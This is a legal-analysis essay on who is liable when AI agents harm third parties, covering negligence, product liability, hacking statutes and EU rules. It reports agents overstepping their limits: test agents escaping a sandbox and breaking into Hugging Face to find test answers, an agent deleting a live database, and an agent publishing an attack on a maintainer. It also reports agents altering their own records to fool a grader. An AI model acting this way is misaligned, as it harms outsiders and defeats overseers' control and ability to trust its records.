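Most instructions are less precise. If the recruiter asks for someone "adaptable", the model has to determine what in a résumé shows adaptability, and the vendor is again taking part in the decision. Roy and colleagues distinguish interpreting evidence from changing a rule. Software interprets evidence when it counts "loss adjuster" as claims experience, and changes the rule when it waives the five-year minimum. But interpretation may be enough to make the vendor liable, because the more the result depends on how the model interprets a word, the less the insurer can be said to have written the criteria.

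A precise rule can still hurt older applicants. In *Kleber v. CareFusion*, a 58-year-old lawyer applied for a job limited to people with no more than seven years' experience. The Seventh Circuit rejected his disparate-impact claim in 2019 because he was an applicant, not an employee. In California, where the *Mobley* judge allows applicants to bring such claims, the insurer would have to justify a similar limit, and the vendor could point out that the insurer chose it.

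If the recruiter types "nobody over fifty", the insurer is liable for intentional discrimination. The vendor's position is less certain. A language model, unlike a spreadsheet, can often detect an unlawful instruction, so an applicant might argue that a vendor should not sell a hiring product that follows one. That argument fits poorly with the agency theory, because software that follows such an instruction is carrying out the insurer's decision rather than making its own.

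### If the applicant uses an AI agent too

If the applicant has an AI assistant rewrite and submit her résumé, her choice of assistant could affect her chances. In *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring*, Xu, Li and Jiang (2025) found that language models favored résumés they had written, even after controlling for quality. The bias against résumés written by people ranged from 67 to 82 percent across the main models tested. *AI evaluators favor job applications written by certain AI models* (2026) also finds a preference independent of the candidate's quality.

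This preference is not unlawful in itself, since no federal statute protects people who write their own résumés. It would matter if older applicants used AI less, or used different models. The insurer's software would then disadvantage them for something that has little to do with claims work, and a model's preference for its own prose is unlikely to qualify as a reasonable factor other than age. The applicant would need evidence of how people of different ages write their applications, which the insurer probably doesn't collect.

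Her assistant could also damage her case by inventing a qualification. If she submits the résumé without checking it, the insurer will treat the false statement as hers. In *McKennon v. Nashville Banner* (1995), the Supreme Court held that misconduct the employer discovers only later does not defeat an employee's age discrimination claim, but generally rules out reinstatement and ends back pay at the date of discovery. Lower courts have applied similar limits to people who lied on job applications. An applicant whose assistant added a licence she never held might therefore prove discrimination but recover very little.

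## Who pays when an agent harms a stranger in a way nobody chose?

A stranger harmed by an AI agent can usually recover only from someone who was careless in building, deploying or supervising it. If everyone took reasonable care, she may have to bear the loss herself under American law. The rejected applicant could rely on hiring statutes, and the businessman at Davos could argue that he had a contract. Someone without such a statute or contract has to sue in tort, and the obvious defendants are the deployer and the user.

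### A hostile blog post, lost data and a break-in

In February 2026 an AI agent submitted code to a shared software project. Scott Shambaugh, one of the maintainers who decide which changes the project accepts, rejected the code, and the agent published a personal attack on him. Yao, who relies on Shambaugh's account, reports that the agent's operator had set it up to find bugs, propose fixes, answer comments and blog. The operator gave it few instructions and did not read the post before it was published.

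The operator gave the agent its access and could have prevented the attack by requiring approval for each post. Whoever designed the software could have made that requirement the default. Shambaugh, whose reputation was at stake, could only respond afterwards.

AI agents also destroy data, as one did at PocketOS in April 2026. Liability for the loss depends on whose data it was. Suppose a firm that handles restaurant bookings gives a coding agent the password to its live database, when a test copy would have done, and the agent deletes everything. The firm granted the access and could have kept a separate backup. The company hosting the database could have asked for confirmation before erasing it. The restaurants that lose a weekend's bookings can sue the firm under their contracts, but they have no contract with the coding agent's vendor.

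*The OpenAI hacking case shows corporate liability can work* (Lopez, 2026) recounts how, in July 2026, about 700 AI agents that OpenAI was testing left their closed environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. The broadcaster KQED reports that OpenAI had told the models to hack, but not to enter another company's servers. The agents were apparently looking there for the answers to their test.

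OpenAI designed the test and chose its safeguards, so it was best placed to prevent the break-in, but Hugging Face detected and ended it. *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* (Dubach, 2026) lists five customer datasets among the things the agents reached. Hugging Face's customers, like the company itself, had no part in the test. Hugging Face found no unauthorised change in the software it shipped.

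### Proving carelessness

To win in negligence, a claimant must show that the defendant owed her a duty of care and breached it, and that the breach caused a foreseeable kind of harm.

**Duty.** People generally owe others a duty not to carelessly injure them or damage their property. They much less often owe a duty to prevent purely financial loss. In *Southern California Gas Leak Cases* (2019), California's highest court refused to let local businesses recover income they lost when a gas leak drove residents away, because the leak had not injured anyone at those businesses or damaged their property.

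This limit matters a great deal for software that mostly handles messages, money and data. The restaurants' lost trade is purely financial, so a negligence claim against the vendor would probably fail unless a court treated the deleted bookings as damaged property, and courts disagree about whether data counts as property.

Attacks on reputation fall under defamation law. Shambaugh would have to identify a false statement of fact, since harsh opinions are lawful, and if he is a private figure he would also have to show at least negligence. The operator could not escape liability merely by saying he never read the post, because a person can publish a defamatory statement carelessly as well as deliberately. Giving an AI agent a blog and never looking at it may count as careless publication.

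**Breach.** Judges sometimes test for carelessness with a formula from *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), a case about a barge that broke loose with nobody aboard. A defendant is careless if a precaution would have cost less than the harm it would probably have prevented:

B < P × L

B is the cost of the precaution, P is the probability of harm without it, and L is the size of the loss. Suppose reading every post would cost the operator $300 of his time a year and would reliably catch anything defamatory. If there is a 2 percent chance each year of a post that does $40,000 of damage, the expected harm is $800. That is more than the $300 cost, so he is careless not to read the posts. If the chance is 0.5 percent, the expected harm is only $200, and he is not careless if he leaves them unread.

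Nobody knows how likely a new kind of software is to cause harm, but each publicised incident makes it harder to claim that the risk was negligible.

**Foreseeability.** AFP's *When rogue AI launches a cyberattack, who is legally responsible?* (2026) reports that OpenAI's developers had not anticipated that the models would escape. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* calls the attack "entirely foreseeable". Both could be right, because the legal test is what a reasonable developer would have anticipated. Only the general kind of harm must be foreseeable, not the exact route.

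California alleges that OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous without the safeguards it puts on public products, and missed signs in the weeks before the Hugging Face break-in that agents had escaped. A separate complaint, quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026), says that agents had reached the internet by 26 May, and that OpenAI took a compromised part of the test environment offline on 5 July and resumed testing on 7 July. If a court accepts those dates, OpenAI will struggle to argue that nobody could have foreseen the break-in. California also says OpenAI has admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, but only incidents before the break-in are relevant to what it should have foreseen.

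The words people use for such events can hide these decisions. *Don't Let 'Misaligned' and 'Rogue' Agents Obscure Corporate Accountability* (Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues, 2026) warns that investigators who concentrate on the model's behaviour rather than management's choices may end up helping the company defend itself. The warning is right as a matter of negligence law, because a court can find only the people involved careless.

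To prove causation, the claimant must show that the harm would probably not have happened if the defendant had taken care. This is difficult with a language model, which may behave differently each time it runs. An expert might be able to say only that a safeguard would have cut the risk of harm from 40 percent to 25 percent.

*Liability for AI Agents* (Herbosch, 2025) points out that medical negligence raises much the same problem, because nobody can be sure how a patient would have responded to proper treatment. In *Herskovits v. Group Health* (1983), for example, Washington's highest court allowed a claim over a late cancer diagnosis that had reduced a man's chance of survival from 39 percent to 25 percent, although he would probably have died anyway. But some states reject this approach, and courts that accept it have mostly confined it to medicine.

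### Treating the software as an employee

A claimant who can't prove that the deployer was careless might argue that it should be liable for its AI agent as it would be for an employee. The usual reasons for holding employers liable under respondeat superior apply fairly well. The deployer profits from the agent's work, can insure against its mistakes, and decides how much to delegate and how closely to supervise. The tasks it assigns and the permissions it grants roughly correspond to an employee's scope of employment.

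Respondeat superior, however, requires an underlying wrong, such as the haulage driver's carelessness. Software owes nobody a duty, so it cannot breach one, and it cannot form the intent that a tort such as fraud requires. A court that applied the doctrine literally would find no wrong for which the deployer could be vicariously liable.

Judges could avoid this problem by asking whether a human employee who did the same thing would have committed a tort. This test is close to Ayres and Balkin's idea of applying objective standards where the law would otherwise require intent. It would work well for familiar jobs, because a court can hear evidence about what a competent bookkeeper or dispatcher does. It would be harder to apply to 700 AI agents working together for two and a half days, because no group of employees has ever worked that way.

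Animals may be a better comparison. A dog owes no duties either, and courts have never had to decide whether a dog was negligent. The keeper of a wild animal is strictly liable for the injuries its dangerous nature causes. Under the traditional rule, a dog's owner is strictly liable only if he knew the dog was unusually dangerous, though many states now have statutes that impose strict liability more broadly.

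The traditional rule on animals, if applied to software, would make a deployer liable once it knew that its AI agent tended to exceed its instructions, without proof of carelessness or an underlying wrong. But the rules on animals mainly concern physical injury. A dog also usually has one keeper, whereas a developer, a vendor and a deployer may each control part of an AI agent.

### When everyone was careful

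Gabriel Weil, an American law professor, argues that negligence law can leave victims with no one they can successfully sue. Nobody yet knows how to make an advanced AI system reliably do what its makers want, so a company can take every precaution a court would consider reasonable and its system may still do serious harm.

The gap can also distort a company's choice between people and software. Suppose a gas company's dispatchers carelessly misjudge ten emergency calls a year, causing $100,000 of damage each time. The company pays $1 million a year under respondeat superior. It then replaces the dispatchers with an AI agent that misjudges six calls a year, and no reasonable test or safeguard would have prevented those errors. Strangers suffer $600,000 of damage a year, and the company pays nothing.

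The software is safer, but switching to it reduces the company's liability by $1 million and the harm by only $400,000. The company would gain by switching even if the software cost $900,000 a year more than the dispatchers, although society would then be $500,000 worse off. A homeowner whose kitchen burned down would also lose her claim because the company changed its staffing.

Herbosch disputes the premise behind such arguments, that AI is uniquely disruptive. Many scholars treat it that way, but he thinks that in economic terms it mostly resembles ordinary products. He thinks its unpredictability and opacity call for limited adjustments to tort law rather than a new system.

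The real incidents so far support him. Nobody chose the attack on Shambaugh or the break-in at Hugging Face, but in each case a claimant could point to an arguably careless choice. In Shambaugh's case, the operator let software publish unread posts. In the Hugging Face case, OpenAI allegedly resumed a test after finding that part of the test environment was compromised. The gap Weil describes arises only when a claimant can't find such a choice.

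But this support may not last. As operators adopt approval steps, spending limits and better monitoring, more of the remaining accidents will be ones that reasonable care could not have prevented. Herbosch also limits his analysis to systems that perform specific tasks and lack general intelligence. The agents in the Hugging Face case had a specific task, but they pursued it somewhere nobody had sent them.

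### Liability without fault

Strict liability would close the gap because the homeowner would have to prove only that the software's error caused the fire, without searching the company's records for a careless decision. It also makes a company consider how much to use a risky product, whereas courts in negligence cases usually ask only how carefully the company used it. Yao cites the law professor David Vladeck, who argues that strict liability may be the only stable solution for advanced AI.

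American courts impose strict liability for abnormally dangerous activities such as blasting. Weil would extend this category to training and deploying advanced AI systems. Under the current test, an activity must carry a highly significant risk of physical harm even when everyone takes reasonable care, and it must not be in common use. Deploying an AI office assistant meets neither condition. Testing models for hacking ability with safeguards removed is a stronger candidate, but the harm at Hugging Face was not physical.

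The main economic objection is that a company would pay for all the harm its AI agent does while receiving only part of the benefit. Herbosch treats this as one of the few ways AI poses a distinct problem. A diagnostic system may be worth far more to patients than its developer can charge for it. If the developer must pay for every error, it may withdraw a product that saves lives.

The objection is weaker where a deployer replaces its own staff with software, because the deployer already pays for their torts. A sensible compromise would make the gas company liable for any error that would have been negligent in a human dispatcher. It would then pay $600,000 if a competent dispatcher would have avoided all six errors, and nothing for calls anyone might have misjudged. The liability rule would no longer favour software over people, and the company would still have a reason to choose software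 that makes fewer mistakes. The compromise doesn't help with jobs no human has done, and no American court has adopted it.

Any form of liability needs a defendant. Lopez notes that California knew whom to sue over Hugging Face because the agents belonged to OpenAI. He imagines an AI agent that copies itself to a rented server and pays its own bills. A victim of such an agent could not trace an owner. He acknowledges that nobody has documented such a case.

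### Yao's use of the log

Yao prefers to keep fault at the centre and to work out from the records who departed from the plan. His framework has three categories:

- **Tool use.** A person controls each step, as with a text editor. The ordinary rules on defective products and warnings apply.
- **Joint planning.** Usually a person sets the goal and the software chooses the means, as at Davos. The category also includes people who act on the software's advice. In *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), for instance, lawyers filed a brief citing court decisions that ChatGPT had invented.
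- **Drift.** The software substitutes a goal of its own. Yao's example is a companion chatbot that begins to encourage self-harm although its user asked for nothing of the kind.

The main evidence is the interaction log, a time-stamped record of instructions, messages, approvals and the software's use of tools. Yao would have courts classify the step that caused the harm, not the whole incident. They would look for a goal set by a person and recorded steps leading from it to the harm. They would also check whether the step was within the software's permissions, and whether it should have required confirmation because it was irreversible, legally significant or likely to affect outsiders.

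If the chain exists, the case involves joint planning, even if nobody authorised the harmful step. Yao then applies the contractor comparison he uses for Davos, which shifts liability from the user towards the developer or deployer. If there is no chain, the software's action resembles a frolic, so the user's vicarious liability ends, and Yao would hold the developer strictly liable for a defective design.

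The attack on Shambaugh fits more than one category. The operator set a lawful goal and left the means to the software, which is joint planning. Yao thinks the agent moved towards drift when it responded to criticism of its code with a personal attack. Publishing the attack brings the case back to joint planning, because the operator had allowed the agent to blog. However, the post affected an outsider and nobody confirmed it. Yao concludes that the operator's liability depends on how much freedom he knowingly gave the agent and whether he ignored warning signs. The developer or deployer may bear primary liability if the product allowed such posts without review.

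This analysis gives a court useful questions to ask, but the result depends on how one describes the agent's purpose. If the post was meant to pressure Shambaugh into accepting the code, it can be traced to the operator's goal, but if it was retaliation, the agent had a new goal. The same log could support either reading, and the model's stated reasons would not settle which is correct.

The comparison with contractors also overlooks that the victim of a careless contractor can sue the contractor, whereas here there is no contractor to sue. Yao treats the developer as the contractor, which is plausible for a company that sells a finished service. It is less plausible for free software that an operator runs on his own computer, since the operator may have turned off the safeguards. Shambaugh would do better to sue the operator for the operator's own carelessness, because that claim doesn't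 depend on any comparison with contractors or employees.

Yao's categories are also of limited use in the Hugging Face case. The agents broke in to find the answers so that they could pass the test OpenAI had set. By Yao's rule, that looks like joint planning, even though people often call the agents "rogue". The category makes little difference to who is liable, because OpenAI was both developer and user.

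The logs may be incomplete or false. Yao acknowledges that the company most likely to be liable often controls the logs. He proposes that courts treat missing or selective records as evidence of a defective design, or make the company disprove the claim. That should discourage a company from deleting records, but records can be unreliable even if nobody at the company tampers with them. Lopez reports that the agents in the Hugging Face incident tried to alter their own records to fool an automated grader.

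Outside reviewers may also see only part of the record. According to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI asked two research groups, METR and Redwood Research, to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July. If agents had first reached the internet by 26 May, the review would leave out the six weeks before 7 July, when OpenAI had its best chance to prevent the attack.

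### Does hacking law apply?

*When a rogue AI agent hacks a company, who is liable?* (Stan, 2026) observes that the law would be clear if a person had broken into these companies. This is largely because hacking statutes require a state of mind. The main federal statute, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, applies to someone who "intentionally" accesses a computer without authorisation. California's equivalent requires the defendant to act "knowingly and without permission".

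In *United States v. Morris* (1991), the Second Circuit upheld the conviction of a graduate student whose self-copying program had crashed computers across the early internet. He had not meant to do any damage, but the court required only that he had meant the program to enter computers he had no right to use. *Morris* does not apply to OpenAI's staff if they never meant the models to leave the test environment.

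Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), a non-profit law group, sued OpenAI in a California court on 29 September 2026. Its complaint says that employees or officers caused the break-in "either with actual knowledge or in willful blindness" (quoted in Lotz, 2026, *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack*). The Supreme Court has described wilful blindness as believing that a fact is highly probable and deliberately avoiding confirmation, whereas missing a warning sign is only negligence. LASST's best evidence is probably the decision to resume testing on 7 July, but LASST would need to show that someone at OpenAI thought at the time that further intrusions were highly likely.

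The complaint also cites records in which some agents described their own actions as "out of scope and unethical". If software is only its user's tool, those records don't establish what anyone at OpenAI knew. California's AB 316 bars a defendant from arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously, but LASST must still prove knowledge.

LASST does not own the computers, so it cannot sue under the hacking statute. It relies instead on California's Unfair Competition Law, which lets private claimants challenge an unlawful business practice if they have lost money or property. LASST says it meets this requirement because its staff diverted dozens of hours to briefing regulators and the public about the incident. California's highest court accepted a similar argument from a doctors' association in 2023, so LASST has a better chance than the housing centre whose claim the Second Circuit dismissed.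 LASST is asking for an injunction, not damages. OpenAI calls the suit "completely without merit".

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November for unfair competition and public nuisance, which covers conduct that endangers the community. These claims fit the known facts better than a hacking claim would, because Bonta can focus on how OpenAI ran its tests and what it told the public about safety. He wants a judge to order changes and make OpenAI give up any profits from the practices he challenges (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*).

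OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified. That would be a weak answer to a negligence claim, because an entire industry can be careless. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), a federal appeals court held tugboat owners responsible for cargo lost in a storm because their boats had no working radios to receive weather warnings, although few tugs carried them at the time.

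Neither suit seeks damages for Hugging Face, the most obvious claimant. Its head, Clément Delangue, said there should be a way to hold companies accountable for such mistakes, but that Hugging Face would not sue for now, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *When Rogue AI Launches a Cyberattack, Who Is Legally Responsible?* (2026).

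## When does liability reach the model developer?

OpenAI built, tested and ran the agents that broke into Hugging Face, so it was clear which company was responsible for them. More often, a developer sells access to its model, a vendor builds an AI agent on it, and the developer never hears of the person the agent harms. That person can sue the developer for negligence, but product liability may be a better claim because it depends more on the product's condition than on anyone's carelessness. Under American law, the developer is probably liable for another company's agent only if the model was defective or the developer helped build it into the agent. Trial judges have let some product claims over AI proceed, but no American appeals court has decided whether a generated answer is a product, according to *The Warning Label* by the newsletter writer scenarica.

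### What the claimant has to prove

The claimant must show that the item is a product, that it was defective, and that the defect injured her or damaged her property. She doesn't have to be the buyer, because courts also protect bystanders. Manufacturers and sellers can both be liable, so a vendor may have to pay for harm caused by a flaw in a part it bought from someone else.

A product can be defective in its manufacture, its design or its warnings. A single heater with a loose wire has a manufacturing defect, but if every heater of that type tips over easily and starts fires, the design is defective. Claims about AI mostly concern design and warnings, because every copy of a model is the same.

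Many states use the test in the *Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability*. A design is defective if a reasonable alternative design would have reduced the foreseeable risk and the product is not reasonably safe without it. In a case about a heater, an expert could point to a cheap switch that cuts the power when the heater falls over. A safer version of a language model is harder to specify. The developer could retrain the model, but nobody can predict exactly how retraining will change its behaviour, and the model may become worse at other work.

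The alternative-design test is easier to apply to the software around the model than to the model itself. For example, a vendor can make an agent ask for confirmation before it deletes anything, and an expert can check whether that works. A claimant who has to prove an alternative design may therefore have an easier case against the vendor than against the developer.

Some states, including California and Florida, also let a claimant show that the product was less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect. The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who killed himself after long conversations with ChatGPT, make this argument against OpenAI, according to *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026). California limits this test to products whose safety people can judge from everyday experience. That may exclude many AI agents, since few people know what to expect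 from, for example, an agent that controls a boiler.

In a failure-to-warn claim, the claimant has to show that a proper warning would have prevented the injury. A developer that sells to businesses can sometimes meet its duty by warning the vendor, if it reasonably relies on the vendor to pass the warning on.

### Garcia v. Character Technologies

American courts were traditionally reluctant to treat software as a product, as Morrison Foerster's *Software Gains New Status as a Product Under Strict Liability Law* explains. The Restatement defines a product as tangible property, and includes other things, such as electricity, if they are distributed and used in a similar way to tangible property. Courts also generally refuse to treat ideas and words as products. A federal judge for that reason rejected a mother's product claim that a video game had inspired a player to stab her son.

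Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old in Florida, spent months talking to chatbots on Character.AI, an app that lets users chat with invented characters. He killed himself in February 2024, moments after exchanging messages with one of the chatbots. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the app's maker, its two founders and Google.

In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), Judge Anne Conway of the US District Court for the Middle District of Florida let most of Garcia's claims proceed. She held that the company's app was a product for claims that arose from defects in the app rather than from "ideas or expressions within the app". Garcia had complained that the app did not check users' ages, gave them no way to exclude indecent content, and had characters programmed to imitate human mannerisms. Conway relied partly on a Florida case in which a Lyft driver hit someone, allegedly because the Lyft app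 had distracted him.

The distinction works well for age checks but is less clear for human mannerisms, because a character that stutters or insists it is a real person does so in words. Conway also declined to decide, at that early stage, whether the chatbot's output was speech that the First Amendment protects.

The claim against Google matters more to developers whose models other companies use. A component supplier is usually not liable for the finished product, because a company that sells the same valve to thousands of factories can't be expected to know how each one uses it. The supplier is liable if the part itself was defective and caused the harm. It is also liable if it substantially participated in integrating the part into the product, and the integration caused the defect that did the harm.

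Conway held that Google would not be a component supplier if Character Technologies had only used technology similar to what Google had made public. But Garcia alleged that Google had contributed its own intellectual property and AI technology to the app's design, and that the app could not have existed without Google's chips and cloud services. Conway found these allegations enough to support a claim that Google had taken part in integrating its technology into the app.

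The reliance on cloud services is doubtful, since renting out computers is different from helping to design what runs on them. Goldman, in *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, suggests that the heartbreaking facts and the unfamiliar technology "flummoxed" Judge Conway. She contrasted Google with a company that had designed car seats with the carmaker Saturn but had not substantially participated in integrating them into the cars. A developer that sells the same model to every paying customer is even less involved than the seat maker was.

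Google and Character Technologies agreed to settle in January 2026, before an appeals court had a chance to clarify these points. *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (JURIST, 2026) reports that the court dismissed the case and gave the parties 90 days to finalise the settlement or reopen the case. The companies also agreed in principle to settle other families' suits, according to *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuits over teen suicides* (Nolan, 2026). Conway's order therefore shows only that such claims can survive a motion to dismiss, and other courts need not follow it.

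### The cases of 2026

In March 2026 a California jury found Meta and YouTube negligent in designing addictive features that harmed a young user. Because the verdict rested on negligence, it didn't settle whether software is a product. SCOCAblog's *The platform is the product* argues that California should hold that it is. The court later denied Meta's post-trial motion and distinguished between harm caused by design features and harm caused by content, according to Boies Schiller Flexner's *What the Social Media Addiction Cases Foreshadow for AI Tort Litigation*. Meta expects to win on appeal.

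The main test of developer liability for language models is in San Francisco, where a court coordinated twelve cases against OpenAI in February 2026 under the title *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases*. The plaintiffs blame ChatGPT's "sycophantic design" and weak safeguards for suicides and delusions, according to National Law Review. OpenAI answers that ChatGPT is a service, not a product. Coordination puts the cases before one judge but does not decide whether ChatGPT is a product or whether OpenAI is liable.

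OpenAI also disputes causation. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025), the company said in the Raine case that ChatGPT had directed the boy to seek help more than 100 times, and that he had told it his suicidal thoughts dated from years before he used it. Arnold & Porter's *How Generative AI Cos. Can Navigate Product Liability Claims* (2026), written for defendants, lists causation among the traditional requirements that still limit such claims.

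Other suits concern people who were not using the chatbot:

- A woman says that GPT-4o fed her former boyfriend's delusions and led him to harass her, as The Volokh Conspiracy's *Lawsuit Against OpenAI for Allegedly Fueling User's Delusions* (2026) describes.
- A federal judge in California let a suit continue over a man who killed his mother and then himself. Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026) explains that the dispute was about overlap with cases in state court, so the ruling did not address whether ChatGPT is a product.
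- Three suits in Florida concern the 2025 mass shooting at Florida State University. OpenAI has asked the court to dismiss them, arguing that ChatGPT cannot be a product, "much less a defective one", according to Law360's *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime*.

These suits resemble claims over AI agents because the victims were third parties, not users of the product. But in each suit, a person chose to cause the harm, and OpenAI argues in Florida that it is not liable for someone else's crime.

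### From chatbots to AI agents

A developer would find that argument harder to make if its model had switched off an alarm or deleted a file by itself. Nobody else would have decided to do it, although the vendor or deployer might have made it possible. The speech defence is weaker too, since a command to a machine communicates no idea to anyone. That defence would be stronger if the agent had published something, as the one that attacked Scott Shambaugh did. Claims over false statements are usually defamation claims, such as the activist Robby Starbuck's suit, which Google must now defend (Claims Journal's *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit* (2026)).

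The kind of harm is a bigger obstacle. The chatbot plaintiffs are mostly suing over deaths and psychological injuries, whereas AI agents have so far mostly caused losses of money, data or reputation. Product liability, like negligence, generally does not cover purely financial loss, so it would not help the restaurants that lost their bookings. The 57-year-old applicant also cannot treat a lost job as an injury to her person or property.

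The chatbot cases also offer courts little guidance on component suppliers, because OpenAI makes both the model and the app. *Garcia* is an exception, but Google's history with Character Technologies was unusually close.

### An agent that turns off an alarm

Suppose a landlord uses an AI agent to run the heating in a block of flats. The vendor built the agent on a general-purpose model and instructed it to clear repeated alarms without disturbing staff. The landlord gave the agent full control of the boiler room, including the alarms, although it only needed to adjust the temperature. One night a carbon monoxide alarm sounds eleven times. The agent turns the alarm off and leaves the boiler running, and the fumes injure a tenant.

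An expert could rebuild that night in a simulator and run it 1,000 times, changing one thing at a time. These invented results show two possibilities:

| What the expert changes | Alarm turned off, case A | Alarm turned off, case B |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 400 | 400 |
| Removes the vendor's instruction about repeated alarms | 10 | 350 |
| Uses a comparable model from another developer | 380 | 5 |
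| Takes away the agent's access to the alarm | 0 | 0 |

In case A the vendor's instruction is the main problem. Almost any model would have followed it, and the developer supplied a sound component that someone else used badly. The tenant should sue the vendor. She would also have a claim against the developer if its engineers had helped write the instruction for this product, or if the developer knew that its model treated safety alarms as interruptions and told nobody.

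Case B suggests that the defect is in the model, which turns the alarm off even without the instruction, while a competing model almost never does. The competing model is evidence that a safer design was feasible, though the developer could reply that it costs more or does other tasks badly. The vendor is still liable in case B because it sold a finished product with a defective part, so the experiment helps to decide whether the developer is liable as well.

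In the last row, limiting the agent's access prevents the injury in both cases, so the landlord's choice not to limit it was one of the causes, though not necessarily a careless one. If the vendor's manual told clients to keep safety alarms out of the agent's reach, the landlord has little excuse. If the product would not install without full access, the fault lies mostly with the vendor. Because the landlord bought the system for its own use and did not sell it, the tenant would sue the landlord for negligence.

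In a real case, an expert would have trouble producing such clear numbers. The developer may have withdrawn the model, and the result could depend on the combination of model and integration, such as an instruction that is harmless with one model and dangerous with another. A court might then find both the model and the integration defective.

### Fine-tuned and downloadable models

Suppose the vendor had fine-tuned the model, or trained it further, on its own examples, including some of technicians silencing nuisance alarms. The expert should test the model as it was before and after fine-tuning. If only the fine-tuned version turns off the alarm, the vendor probably introduced the defect, and the developer can argue that its product changed substantially after the sale. That defence is weaker if the developer sold fine-tuning as a service. Fine-tuning can weaken a model's safety training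 even when the new examples look harmless, so the developer may have had to warn the vendor of this risk or supply a test for it.

Strict product liability applies to commercial distribution, so a developer that releases an open-weight model for free may fall outside it. But commercial distribution can include giving a product away to promote another business. A company that releases a model to attract customers to its paid services might therefore count as a commercial distributor. A university that publishes one for research probably would not, although a claimant could still sue it for negligence.

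*Garcia* distinguishes publishing an idea from supplying a component. A developer that describes its methods in a paper has not supplied a component to a company that builds something similar, but a file of model weights is much more like one. The claimant would still have to show that the model was defective when the developer released it, which is difficult if someone later removed the safeguards. She could argue that the developer should have expected this and made the model harder to alter, but there is no established test for how resistant to alteration a model must be. The developer also can't withdraw or repair copies that other people hold, so its testing before release is more important.

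### The European Union's new rules

European claimants will soon have a clearer way to hold model developers liable. The EU has had strict product liability since 1985 and updated the rules in 2024, according to the European Commission's *Liability for defective products*. Directive 2024/2853 expressly treats software, including AI systems, as a product. It covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, which is also the deadline for member states to write it into national law.

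The tenant could sue the vendor as the manufacturer. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) stresses that a company which sells an AI agent under its own brand is liable without fault for harm to people. The tenant could also sue the model developer if a defect in its component made the whole product defective. The developer has a defence if the defect came from the design of the vendor's product or from the vendor's instructions to the developer, much as in case A. A company that substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control becomes liable as a manufacturer. This could include a vendor that heavily fine-tunes a model.

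Liability can also arise after the sale. Januschewsky (2026), in *Neue Produkthaftung*, points out that a faulty update or a missing security update can make a manufacturer liable while it still controls the software.

The directive also makes defects easier to prove. If the tenant presents a plausible claim, a court can order the companies to disclose relevant evidence, with protection for trade secrets. The court must presume that the product was defective in any of these situations:

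- The defendant fails to disclose the evidence.
- The product breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of harm.
- The product obviously malfunctions in reasonably foreseeable use.

If technical complexity still makes it excessively difficult for the claimant to prove a defect, causation or both, the court must presume whichever of them she shows to be likely. The defendant can rebut each presumption. An American claimant can demand documents too, but she generally gets no such presumption merely because a model is hard to understand.

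The rules cover death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to private property and the loss of private data. They do not cover discrimination, purely financial loss, or property and data that people use only for business. The tenant could claim for her injury and ruined furniture, but the rejected applicant and the restaurants would get nothing. A customer whose AI agent lost money would also get nothing, and ActuIA notes that JPMorgan leaves such losses to its clients.

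Free and open-source software falls outside the directive if nobody supplies it in the course of a commercial activity. If a vendor builds such a model into a product it sells, the vendor is liable rather than the people who released the model. A company that releases weights as part of its business can't assume it has the same protection.

Not every member state will meet the deadline. Januschewsky reported on 4 December 2026 that Austria's consultation on a draft law had ended on 12 November but the government had not yet put a bill before parliament. A claimant generally cannot enforce a directive directly against a private company, so until Austria passes the new law, she would have to rely on the existing statute. Judges must read that statute in line with the directive as far as the statute's wording allows.

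A second proposal, the AI Liability Directive of 2022, would have helped people who have to prove fault by letting courts order disclosure about high-risk AI systems and, in some cases, presume that a defendant's fault had caused the system's output. It could have helped with harms that product liability doesn't cover. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement.

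Some lawmakers want to try again. In *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026), the Italian MEP Brando Benifei discusses the gaps left by the withdrawal and the difficulty of dividing responsibility among companies. Jahangir adds that some recent incidents caused harm during testing, before any commercial release. The product rules fit such incidents badly because a manufacturer can defend itself by showing that it never put the product on the market.

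### Should developers pay more often?

One argument for holding model developers liable is that a few companies supply the models behind most AI agents, so one correction can make thousands of products safer. Developers can also usually pay compensation for a serious injury, while a small vendor may not be able to. Rossini (2026), in *When AI Agents Act, Who Answers?*, sees the gaps in liability for AI agents as especially serious for model developers.

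Developers can reply that they don't know whether a client will use a model to write advertisements or to run a boiler. If they had to pay for every bad use, they would have to supervise their clients' businesses or refuse many of them. This is the reasoning behind the component rule, and it is persuasive in case A. It is much weaker in case B, because a developer doesn't need to know who the client will be to test whether its model switches off safeguards that get in its way.

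Another objection is that liability will slow down useful products. European lawmakers were divided over this in October 2026, when a Green MEP said, "If a phone charger explodes in your house, we never call it innovative" (quoted in Stanciuc, 2026, *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*). The comparison answers the claim that new technology deserves a general exemption. But engineers understand why chargers explode much better than why a model ignores an instruction, so a developer may be unable to remove the danger at a reasonable cost. Liability would then work mainly by making the developer charge more, restrict risky uses or delay release.

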